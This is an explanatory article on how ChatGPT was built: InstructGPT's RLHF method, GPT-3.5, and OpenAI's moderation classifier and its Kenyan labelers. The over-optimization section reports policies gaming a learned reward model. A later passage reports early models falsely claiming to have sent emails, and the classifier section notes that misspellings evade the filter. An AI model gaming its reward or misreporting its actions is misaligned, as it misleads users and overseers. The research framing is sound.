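# ChatGPT's Launch and the First Months of Mass-Market Assistant Training, 2022 to 2023

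## Language models and human feedback before ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a chat assistant that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022 as a free "research preview". It was the first assistant of its kind to reach a mass public, and by mid-2023 rival laboratories, open-model developers and regulators had all reacted to it. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT, a family of models from January 2022, and said it had trained ChatGPT using the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

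### Why a base model continues a question

A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a passage, software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During training, the model predicts each next token in a large collection of web pages, books and other documents, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) to make the actual next token more probable. A model trained only in this way is called a base model. GPT-3, the OpenAI model on which InstructGPT is based, has 175 billion parameters in its largest version.

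A base model contains a lot of information about the world but has not been trained to answer people. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training (everything done to a model after the base model is finished). Given the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a base model completed it with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model trained as an assistant gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

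GPT-3 handled requests less well than unfinished sentences. According to Fortune (2022), a customer who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well get a string of similar phrases back. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, includes an example in which GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece and produced three more requests for stories. Asked what a certain list did in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options. The team chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. The behavior still follows from its training, because a line on the web that asks for a story often appears in a list of writing exercises, where the most likely next line is another exercise.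 Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment research, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that predicting the next word is very different from doing the task a user wants done.

### Models built for conversation

Google had already built models that replied to people, but their main goal was good conversation. Carrying out whatever written task a user typed in, such as rewriting an email or outlining an essay, was at most a secondary concern. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation and meant to talk like a human on any topic. Raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what had come before. The researchers needed the second question because a dummy program that said only "I don't know" and "ok"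 got 70% of its replies marked as sensible. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, against 86% for people. Google's later model, presented in *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), had up to 137 billion parameters, and raters also judged whether its replies were interesting, safe and supported by known sources. Trained on those ratings, LaMDA generated several candidate replies, dropped the ones it predicted to be unsafe and chose the best of the rest by predicted quality. It could also look up facts with a search tool.

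### The InstructGPT recipe

OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers had first used RLHF to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, then models that summarized text. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the full range of requests that OpenAI's paying customers typed into its models. Open-ended writing made up 46% of those requests. Question answering, brainstorming, rewriting and chat made up most of the rest.

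OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The labelers wrote the answers the model should give to about 13,000 prompts. They also had to write most of the prompts, because customers of plain GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. OpenAI then continued the model's next-token training on these demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning, so that the model learned to imitate them.

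OpenAI's earlier paper on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), had pointed out a weakness of imitation. Next-token training does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as the wrong choice between two synonyms. It also rewards the model for copying poor demonstrations along with good ones. Judging answers is easier than writing them, and it lets people compare answers directly. So for about 33,000 prompts, the labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so the labelers could produce many comparisons with little effort.

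From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model. This is a copy of a fine-tuned language model, here with 6 billion parameters, whose last layer has made way for one that puts out a single number, the score of an answer to a given prompt. For each pair the training minimizes

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where r is the score, log is the natural logarithm and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and so the model in effect predicts a 73% chance that a labeler would choose the first answer. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. Had the labeler chosen the other answer, the predicted chance of that choice would have been 27% and the loss 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores towards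 each other and then past. Only differences enter the formula, so a score has no meaning on its own. OpenAI fixed the zero point by shifting all scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

The reward model, which stood in for a human judge, predicted labelers' choices nearly as well as another labeler would have. In a test with five groups of labelers, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of a group they had not been trained on 70% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and a single score could not represent their disagreement on the rest.

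The last step needs no further human labels. The model answers prompts from a pool of about 31,000 that customers had submitted, and the reward model scores each answer. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO restrains the size of each update, so the model changes only gradually.

Many gradual changes can still add up to a large one, and for that reason OpenAI subtracted a second quantity from the score, a penalty for drifting from the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

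reward = r(answer) − β × log( p_new(answer) / p_start(answer) )

Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and the current model is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write an answer that scores 1.5. Since log 20 is about 3.0, the penalty is 0.3 and the reward falls to 1.2. The average of this logarithm over the current model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the model from settling on one narrow kind of answer and keeps its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where the scores are somewhat reliable.

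Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some academic tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in ordinary next-token training on text from GPT-3's original data. Strengthening the drift penalty did not have the same effect. In the paper, "InstructGPT" refers to the models trained with this mixture.

### When a learned score goes too high

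The reward model approximates human judgment from a limited sample of people's choices. A model under strong pressure to raise its score will eventually find answers that score well but that people dislike. This is called over-optimization, and the best direct evidence of it with human judges comes from the summarization project. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against one reward model, varying the drift penalty so that some stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared the results with summaries that the original Reddit posters had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

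Tracing that curve in detail takes more human judgements than anyone wanted to pay for. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the cost with a simulation. They let InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model play the part of the humans and called its scores the "gold" reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, from which they trained smaller reward models, and they then optimized language models against the smaller ones while watching the gold score. It rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning the curve followed

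gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, to take easy numbers, the gold score peaks at about 1.36 when d reaches 2.7, and by d = 7.4 it is back where it started, with all the benefit of the training gone. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

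These experiments used no human judges, so they measure how one learned score diverges from another. The shape of the curve agrees with what Stiennon and colleagues saw with real labelers, which is a good reason to take it seriously. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging the answers in place of people. It is less clear how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for this.

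Lambert calls the drift penalty the main defense against over-optimization, but in the simulation it did less than that suggests. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their particular settings. If it holds, the penalty limits the damage but doesn't make the reward model harder to exploit, and the developer still has to judge how far to optimize. OpenAI's launch announcement gave over-optimization as one cause of ChatGPT's wordiness.

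### What the labelers preferred

The main test of InstructGPT used prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. Labelers who had not written the prompts compared the answers, and each model was scored by how often they preferred its answer to that of a common baseline, the 175-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning alone. Plain GPT-3 came last. It did better with a carefully written preamble, the best that two researchers found when they competed for an hour each. Supervised fine-tuning improved on that, and PPO improved on it further. The result that drew attention was that labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. In direct comparisons between models of equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt to guide it.

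Ouyang and colleagues addressed two obvious objections in the paper. The judges might have preferred InstructGPT because it was built to their own taste, so the team hired other labelers who had produced no training data, and these preferred it at about the same rate. The prompts might also have favored InstructGPT, since customers had written them for its early versions, so the team repeated the test with prompts written for GPT-3 and got much the same result. A narrower worry remains, because the second group of labelers came from the same two suppliers as the first, a single labeler judged most comparisons, and no one asked the customers whether they had got what they wanted. The team acknowledged that they had aligned the model to a small group of mostly English-speaking contractors, to the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and to OpenAI's customers.

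InstructGPT was also more accurate than GPT-3, though this gain was smaller than the gain in preference. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, its answer began with a claim that no one could accurately predict the outcome. The team suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedging in general because labelers had been told to reward humility about uncertain matters.

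OpenAI announced the InstructGPT models on 27 January 2022 and made them the default for its customers the same day. The announcement post, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, reported that the tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data that went into the base model, and argued that so little training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user when training the InstructGPT models, and in most cases they followed harmful instructions as well as harmless ones. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but much more when told to be toxic. OpenAI suggested training models to refuse certain instructions, but said that doing so reliably was an open research problem.

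## How the chat model was built in 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months after InstructGPT, and in that time it changed both the base model and its tuning method. It replaced GPT-3, the base for InstructGPT, with a model from the newer GPT-3.5 series, which it finished training in early 2022 on supercomputers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5

The public first heard of GPT-3.5 in the week of ChatGPT's launch. A news report published the day after the launch, *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5*, described it as a previously unannounced improvement on GPT-3. OpenAI's customers had already been using a GPT-3.5 model for months under the name text-davinci-002. Find AI List, a catalogue of models, dates that model to March 2022. "Davinci" was OpenAI's name for the largest size of GPT-3, so the new model's name didn't indicate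 that its base model had changed.

OpenAI explained which model was built from which in its model index, a web page for researchers that it later took down. Part of the text survives on a bookmarking site, scuttle.klotz.me. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) gives the same sequence, based on the index as it stood in January 2023. The first model in the sequence is code-davinci-002, a base model that OpenAI trained on text and computer code from before the last quarter of 2021 and recommended for completing programs.

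| Model | Date | Base model | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | – | None |
| InstructGPT, as in the paper | January 2022 | GPT-3 | RLHF |
| code-davinci-002 | Early 2022 | – | None |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised, on demonstrations and highly rated samples |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF, with dialogue data |
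| gpt-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | GPT-3.5 | The chat model, as sold to developers |

The InstructGPT that Ouyang and colleagues described in their paper was built from GPT-3, but OpenAI later used the same name for models built from GPT-3.5. Its index, for example, listed text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model built on code-davinci-002. Many accounts get InstructGPT's history wrong because of this shared name. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an interview with four OpenAI staff for MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2023) mistakenly described the InstructGPT of January 2022 as a version of GPT-3.5. One of the four, the scientist Liam Fedus, told Heaven that ChatGPT and InstructGPT came from the same language model, which is correct if he meant the later InstructGPT models.

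The tuning method also changed, though less neatly than the InstructGPT paper suggests. According to an explanation from Scale AI, which had supplied some of OpenAI's labelers, quoted in VentureBeat (2022), OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on the model's own answers that labelers had scored highly. In the index, OpenAI specified a score of 7 out of 7 and gave the same method for text-davinci-001, the GPT-3 version that customers could use. This method uses human judgment but no reward model. The model learns to imitate its best answers, but the training never directly lowers the probability of bad ones. OpenAI moved to full RLHF with text-davinci-003.

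The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* illustrates the difference with a question from someone planning a web application, who asked which backend frameworks were available and what their pros and cons were. The older model named three frameworks and wrote that each had its own pros and cons, without giving any. The newer one wrote a numbered list with the pros and cons of each. Jan Leike commented at the time that text-davinci-003 scored higher with human raters "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model. OpenAI released ChatGPT two days later, and he and his colleagues went on to make the same claim about it.

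### From a web-browsing model to a chat assistant

John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led the work on ChatGPT, traced the project to WebGPT, a 2021 system that answered questions with the help of a web browser. On the podcast TalkRL in 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, he described how WebGPT worked; a machine-made transcript is available on Hugging Face. The researchers had noticed that GPT-3 often wrote plausible nonsense, and they wanted to see whether looking things up would help. They began with trivia questions, where web search easily raised the model's accuracy, and then moved to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of anything from science to current events.

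WebGPT worked entirely in text, writing commands to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a useful passage. Once it had enough material, it wrote a command to stop browsing and then composed an answer with citations. OpenAI trained the browsing and the writing together, using demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning, much as with InstructGPT. The citations were partly for the raters, who often knew nothing about the subject and needed something to check the answer against. Even so, a rater could take half an hour to compare two answers, and the comparison showed only which was better. The raters also scored coherence and factual accuracy separately, but training on those scores brought hardly any improvement.

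WebGPT took one question at a time, which Schulman came to see as a limitation. He told Patel in the podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that question answering naturally belongs in a chat because people want to ask follow-up questions and a model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. The team therefore decided to make the next version conversational. Schulman knew of Google's Meena and LaMDA, but thought of them as chatbots for fun, good at playing a persona and of little use for rewriting code. His team built on GPT-3.5, soon found that it was good at helping with code, and worked on the assistant for most of 2022.

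The chat model could browse the web at first, but the team later gave browsing less emphasis because the model could answer so much from what it had learned in training. This made the product simpler but removed the citations that had let WebGPT's raters check unfamiliar claims. OpenAI conceded in its launch post that its reinforcement learning had no source of truth.

According to Schulman, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort was then on instruction-following models, because those were the ones it sold, and staff first tuned GPT-4 with the same methods. The results excited everyone, and some outputs were amazing, but the model also fabricated a lot and occasionally wrote something unhinged, so OpenAI did not consider it ready for release. With attention on GPT-4, people forgot for a while about chat, which Schulman called an "alternative branch".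 His team then developed the chat model further and mixed the instruction data with the chat data, hoping to get the best of both.

The launch post confirms that OpenAI mixed the data. The rest of the account, including the August date and the period of neglect, is the recollection of one participant, Schulman, who said he could not remember several details exactly. If he is right about the date, OpenAI had already had a better base model for about three months when it released ChatGPT on the old one.

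### The training method OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI published no paper on ChatGPT. Its launch post describes the method in two paragraphs, and the account below covers nearly all of that description.

OpenAI started with supervised fine-tuning. People OpenAI called AI trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could use replies suggested by a model as a starting point. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue. The post does not describe the conversion, but the obvious way is to turn each instruction into a user's message and each demonstration into the assistant's reply, giving a conversation of one exchange.

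The chat model still predicts the next token, as earlier models did, but the text it continues is laid out as a conversation in which the assistant's reply comes next. When OpenAI opened the model to developers in March 2023, it explained that they should send a sequence of messages with some accompanying information, whereas earlier models had taken a single stretch of text. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* notes that software then converts the messages into one sequence of tokens.

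To build the reward model, OpenAI used conversations between trainers and the chatbot. It picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, had the model generate several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them by quality. Leike told Heaven that a large group of people compared the responses and that most of the criteria came from InstructGPT, where answers were meant to be helpful, truthful and nontoxic. Other criteria were specific to an assistant. The chatbot should ask a follow-up question when a request is unclear, make plain that it is an AI system, claim no identity or ability that it lacks, and refuse requests for things it is not supposed to do.

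Ranking single messages kept the problem close to InstructGPT's. On TalkRL, Schulman described OpenAI's work up to then as a one-step task, in which the model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score. If the score came only at the end of a long conversation, the training procedure would have to determine which messages had contributed to it, which he expected to require a somewhat different method. When alternatives are ranked at one point in a conversation, everything said so far can serve as the prompt, so the one-step method still works.

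The way OpenAI collected rankings may have made the model less likely to ask clarifying questions. A clarifying question helps only in the next turn, which a trainer comparing it with a full answer has to imagine. In the launch post, OpenAI listed as a limitation that the model usually guessed what the user meant when it would ideally have asked. This was a clear shortfall, since clarifying questions had been one of Schulman's reasons for wanting a chat model and were one of Leike's criteria for the trainers. OpenAI did not give a cause, and the ranking method is only one possible explanation.

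In the last step, OpenAI trained the model with PPO against the reward model, and it "performed several iterations of this process". Schulman explained on TalkRL that one pass is seldom enough because, as over-optimization sets in, the model's answers stop resembling those that people compared. The developers therefore collect comparisons of the new answers, refit the reward model and train further. The new comparisons make the reward model's scores trustworthy for the answers the model now gives, which the drift penalty can't do because it only limits how far the model changes.

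### Why dialogue helped

Fedus told Heaven that the conversational data turned out to have "a big positive impact" on the model. Schulman told Patel that instruction-following models had a poorly defined task, to complete a piece of text in a nice or helpful way, which was confusing for both the model and the labelers who had to write or judge the answers. If a customer submits half an email, for example, a labeler might finish it, correct it or comment on it, and two labelers can reasonably choose differently. The roles in a chat are fixed, and Schulman said people already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so it was much easier for them to see what the model was supposed to do. He credited this with giving the model a more coherent personality and more reliably sensible behavior.

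The idea that dialogue made the task clearer is plausible, and it fits the fact that InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. If it is right, ChatGPT's trainers should have agreed more often, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI did not publish their agreement rate.

Schulman also said that early versions of the model, when asked to send an email or call an Uber, would reply that they had done so, although they could do neither. He remembered the team writing "something like 30" examples in which the assistant explained that it lacked some ability. Mixed in with all the other data, these were enough to fix the problem, and the model also began to decline tasks that none of the examples mentioned. He compared this to the team's finding that a model tuned only on English conversations also behaves like an assistant in Spanish. In both cases,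 a little data seems to have established what kind of character the model should write for, with the rest of its behavior coming from what the base model had already learned.

OpenAI's launch post compares InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's responses to a prompt with a false premise, in which a user asks about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. Ouyang and colleagues had already reported that InstructGPT could accept false premises, but because OpenAI chose the example, it cannot show how often ChatGPT caught them.

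Thirty examples can teach a model to say that it cannot send email, because that statement is the same in every conversation. The model can still be wrong about history, because avoiding those errors would require a reliable signal of which facts it has learned, which is much harder to train. Schulman claimed that fairly simple methods could make a lot of progress on fabrication, but not that they could end it. OpenAI put plausible but incorrect answers first in its list of the model's limitations.

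### Whether ChatGPT was more capable

Within two weeks of the launch, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) published an attempt to trace the source of ChatGPT's abilities, which they said went well beyond what many language researchers had expected. But Schulman, of OpenAI, told Heaven that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of its predecessors, and that it was simply more accessible and usable. His colleague Leike said it was not fundamentally more capable than what OpenAI had before, and that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year.

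The two reactions are easier to reconcile because each side was comparing ChatGPT with a different model. Fu and colleagues wrote that expectations were based on the original GPT-3, which they called not that strong. Schulman and Leike were comparing it with other models built on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 came from a new base model trained on a great deal of text and code. OpenAI had quietly added that model to its product line under an old name, so many people first saw the improvement in ChatGPT. Much of the progress that seemed sudden in November 2022 had therefore happened by that spring.

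Other sources give the staff's claim some support. The 2023 paper on multiple-choice questions notes that gpt-3.5-turbo reportedly matched text-davinci-003 at a tenth of the cost, and OpenAI wrote that early testers had switched to gpt-3.5-turbo with only small changes to their prompts. But there is still little documentation for the claim. The launch post contains no benchmark results, Schulman gave Heaven no figures, and a direct comparison is no longer possible because OpenAI set 4 January 2024 as the date for withdrawing all three text-davinci models.

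ChatGPT was a real change even without a new capability. Schulman thought the model had become better at inferring what people meant, and that they could reach the result they wanted by going back and forth with it. A typical benchmark poses a self-contained question with a known answer, using a carefully written prompt. It does not test whether someone with no practice at prompting gets what they want, or whether a second message can rescue a poor first answer. Leike also called the change amazing progress in making the model do what people want. Most users get little from an ability that only a skilled prompter can bring out, and on that view ChatGPT made much of the existing ability usable for the first time.

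### Whether outsiders could have built it

If the base models had been on sale since the spring, another company might have made ChatGPT first. Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have done it with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and Schulman answered, "Not exactly." He did not remember which models customers could fine-tune at the time. If GPT-3.5 was one of them, he thought an outsider could have come decently close, but not with a single round of training on text written by people.

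His reason was that even excellent human writing is hard for a model to fit perfectly. A person may write an answer that depends on knowledge or skill the model lacks, and the model then learns to imitate its form without its substance. Schulman suggested that a developer who did not want to use reinforcement learning could instead repeat the supervised step several times, with people editing the model's own answers each time. An edited answer stays close to something the model can already produce, and the edits correct mistakes it actually makes. OpenAI's trainers worked partly in this way, since they could see model suggestions while writing their dialogues. Schulman thought the resulting model could have come pretty close to ChatGPT, but that the work would have been "non-trivial".

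Schulman also mentioned a shorter route. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released another instruction-following model trained with reinforcement learning, evidently text-davinci-003, and putting a chat interface on it would also have come decently close to ChatGPT. That model was good at prose and poetry but worse at facts and at recognizing its own limits. Outsiders had only two days to try this before ChatGPT appeared. They could have built on text-davinci-002 from March, but Schulman did not say how well that would have worked.

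Money was another obstacle. Find AI List gives the price of text-davinci-002 as 2 cents per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, a free service with 100,000 daily users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, would have paid OpenAI $20,000 a day. Chat is an expensive way to use a language model because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. OpenAI paid only its own computing costs and had a reason to bear them, since it wanted to see how people used the model. In March 2023 it began selling gpt-3.5-turbo at a tenth of the price of its other GPT-3.5 models, and a small company could then afford to run its own chat service.

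A well-funded outsider could probably have done the tuning itself. InstructGPT had needed only a few dozen contractors, and Leike said that aligning text-davinci-003 took very little computation and data compared with training the base model. An outsider lacked the base model and the practical knowledge of a team that had repeated the cycle of comparison and retraining on several projects. Schulman, an insider with every reason to value that experience, still estimated the gap at a few rounds of careful work.

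### What OpenAI did not disclose

The InstructGPT paper gives the sizes of its models and reward model, the number of prompts at each stage, and the agreement between labelers. OpenAI published none of these figures for ChatGPT. It also did not disclose how much text and code went into GPT-3.5, how much computation the training took, how many trainers, dialogues and rankings it used, or what instructions the trainers worked from. It said there were several iterations, but not exactly how many or in what proportions it mixed old and new data. In the post, OpenAI did not specify which GPT-3.5 model it tuned to make ChatGPT. It could have been the base model or one that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions.

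People have guessed at the missing details, especially model size. The catalogue Find AI List gives text-davinci-002 a size of 175 billion parameters. *GPT-3.5 Turbo*, an entry in the LLM Reference catalogue, lists the later chat model at 20 billion. Neither figure comes from OpenAI.

The larger number is GPT-3's published size. It could be right, but text-davinci-002 had a different base model, and the shared name "davinci" is weak evidence that the two networks are the same size. Find AI List also describes text-davinci-002 as a GPT-3 model, which contradicts OpenAI's own index and suggests that whoever compiled the entry copied the old specifications along with the old name.

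The best argument for the smaller number is that OpenAI cut its price to a tenth, and a model with 20 billion parameters needs roughly a ninth of the computation per token of one with 175 billion. But a company can also lower its costs by storing the parameters at lower precision, handling many users' requests together or using its chips more fully. OpenAI said "system-wide optimizations" had cut ChatGPT's costs by 90% since December, but did not say whether they included a smaller model.

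The two figures are also about different models, so both could be correct, or neither. OpenAI stated that gpt-3.5-turbo was the model in use in ChatGPT in March 2023, but not that it was the model launched in November. The tenfold fall in cost suggests that OpenAI may have replaced the model in between. Quoting 175 billion or 20 billion as "the size of ChatGPT" therefore means guessing both the number and the version of ChatGPT it applies to.

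## The toxicity filter and its Kenyan labelers

OpenAI used RLHF to keep ChatGPT from writing abusive text, and also built a moderation classifier, a separate model that estimates how likely a passage is to be sexual, hateful, violent or otherwise unwanted. Workers in Nairobi labeled text for this effort. Most people first heard of them in January 2023, when TIME reported that they had earned less than $2 an hour.

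### Why OpenAI wanted a classifier as well

RLHF changes how likely a model is to give each answer, but it doesn't guarantee any particular answer. InstructGPT, for example, followed most harmful instructions. RLHF also happens only after the base model has learned from hundreds of billions of words of web text. Perrigo's TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), estimated that even hundreds of people would have needed decades to search that text by hand.

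A developer can use a classifier to find and remove unwanted text from a dataset before training, check a user's message before the model answers, and check the answer before the user sees it. Checking only the message would miss vile answers to innocent requests. It could also block someone who pastes in a threatening letter and asks what to do about it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company eventually built its detector into ChatGPT, and that the Kenyan labeling also helped remove toxic text from training data.

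The classifier could not replace RLHF either. It detected only a few kinds of offensive text, so it would miss a polite, accurate explanation of how to commit fraud. OpenAI had to train the chat model itself to refuse requests for such explanations.

### How the classifier learned its categories

Three months before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published its method in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022). The paper defined five broad categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. It divided the first three by severity. For example, a neutral mention of a group's identity is acceptable, a derogatory stereotype counts as hateful, and a call for violence against the group counts as both hateful and threatening. The finer divisions left labelers with fewer borderline cases to disagree about.

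The classifier is a small GPT model whose last layer the team replaced with eight small networks. Five of them score the broad categories, and the other three score the worst subcategories: sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence. The design resembles a reward model's, but the team trained the classifier on passages that people labeled one at a time, not on comparisons.

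When the labeling instructions were vague, labelers relied on their own judgment, and their inconsistent labels confused the model. OpenAI therefore held regular sessions to discuss ambiguous passages and disagreements between the outside labelers and its own auditors, then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions.

Checking the labelers' work was harder than it sounds. About 97% of the text that OpenAI's customers sent through its models was safe, so a labeler who marked everything safe would be right 97% of the time. The auditors instead took, for each category, 10 passages that labelers had marked as undesired and 10 that the model considered more likely undesired than not. From these they calculated the F1 score:

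F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of marked passages that are undesired, and recall is the share of undesired passages that the labeler marked. Suppose 10 passages in 1,000 are undesired and a labeler marks 12, of which 8 are correct. The labeler's accuracy is 99.4%, but precision is only 67% and recall 80%, for an F1 of 0.73.

### Finding rare text

Undesired text was so rare that random sampling would have wasted most of the labelers' time. Threatening hate made up 0.03% of a random sample, so finding 100 examples would have meant reading about 330,000 passages. Markov and colleagues instead used active learning, in which the current version of the model helps to choose what people label next. The model scored a large random batch of customers' text, and the team picked some passages at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to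 0.5, where the model was least certain. Labelers read these passages, and the team retrained the model on their labels and repeated the process.

To measure the benefit, the team started with 6,000 labeled public examples and ran three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 passages from 500,000. They compared the result with random selection. The table gives the share of passages in each category under both methods and the finished classifier's accuracy on a public test set. Accuracy here is the area under the precision-recall curve, which in effect averages precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

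| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% | 0.97 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 0.76 |
| Hateful | 0.17% | 3.09% | 0.80 |
| Hateful and threatening | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.73 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 0.74 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 0.61 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 0.81 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 0.62 |

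With active learning, labelers would need to read about 15,000 passages to find 100 examples of threatening hate. About 3 passages in 100 contained something undesired under random selection, compared with 40 in 100 under active learning. Labelers therefore read far less in total, but a much larger share of it is disturbing. The paper does not discuss this burden on them.

OpenAI tried to reduce the amount of text people had to read by having GPT-3 write fictional forum posts about self-harm and by filling in sentence templates to produce both hateful and harmless examples. These synthetic examples helped in some cases but did not replace labels on customers' text. In one experiment, a classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.06 for self-harm on customers' text. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labeled passages from customers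 raised it to 0.62.

### Where the classifier failed

On the public test set, the classifier beat Perspective, an established tool for detecting toxic comments, in every category that both covered. OpenAI had labeled that test set using its own definitions, which gave its classifier an advantage. On comments labeled by Perspective's makers, Perspective did better on four of five labels. The comparison was fairer on two outside collections of hate speech that OpenAI had not trained on, and its classifier did modestly better there.

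Many of the filter's errors came from giving too much weight to particular words or phrases. Of 21 training examples containing the phrase "all immigrants", 17 were hateful, and the model learned to classify the phrase as hateful. It gave high scores for hate and violence to sentences containing the word "black", even sentences about cats. Text containing a hash sign also scored high, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. Adding balanced synthetic examples reduced these errors but did not eliminate them, and the word "gay" could still raise the hate score. Misspellings and spaces between letters could hide an offensive word from the filter. Only about 5% of the training text was in a language other than English, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested the filter on non-English text.

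Ignoring context caused a different kind of error. "I will kill you" counts as violence under the definitions, even in a novel, where it may be unobjectionable. More training data would not fix this, because the labels do not distinguish fiction from real threats.

### The work in Nairobi

Markov and colleagues thanked their data workers but did not name the firms that employed them. Perrigo identified one as Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, which marketed itself as an "ethical AI" business. He had hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four workers, who spoke anonymously. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's staff had contributed to its detector. Neither side said that the Sama workers' labels were used for the classifier in the paper, but the dates and subjects make this likely.

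In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labeling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen people worked in three teams, one for each subject. The passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child abuse, murder and torture in detail. One of four workers who spoke about the job said he had recurring visions of a passage, and all four said the work had mentally scarred them.

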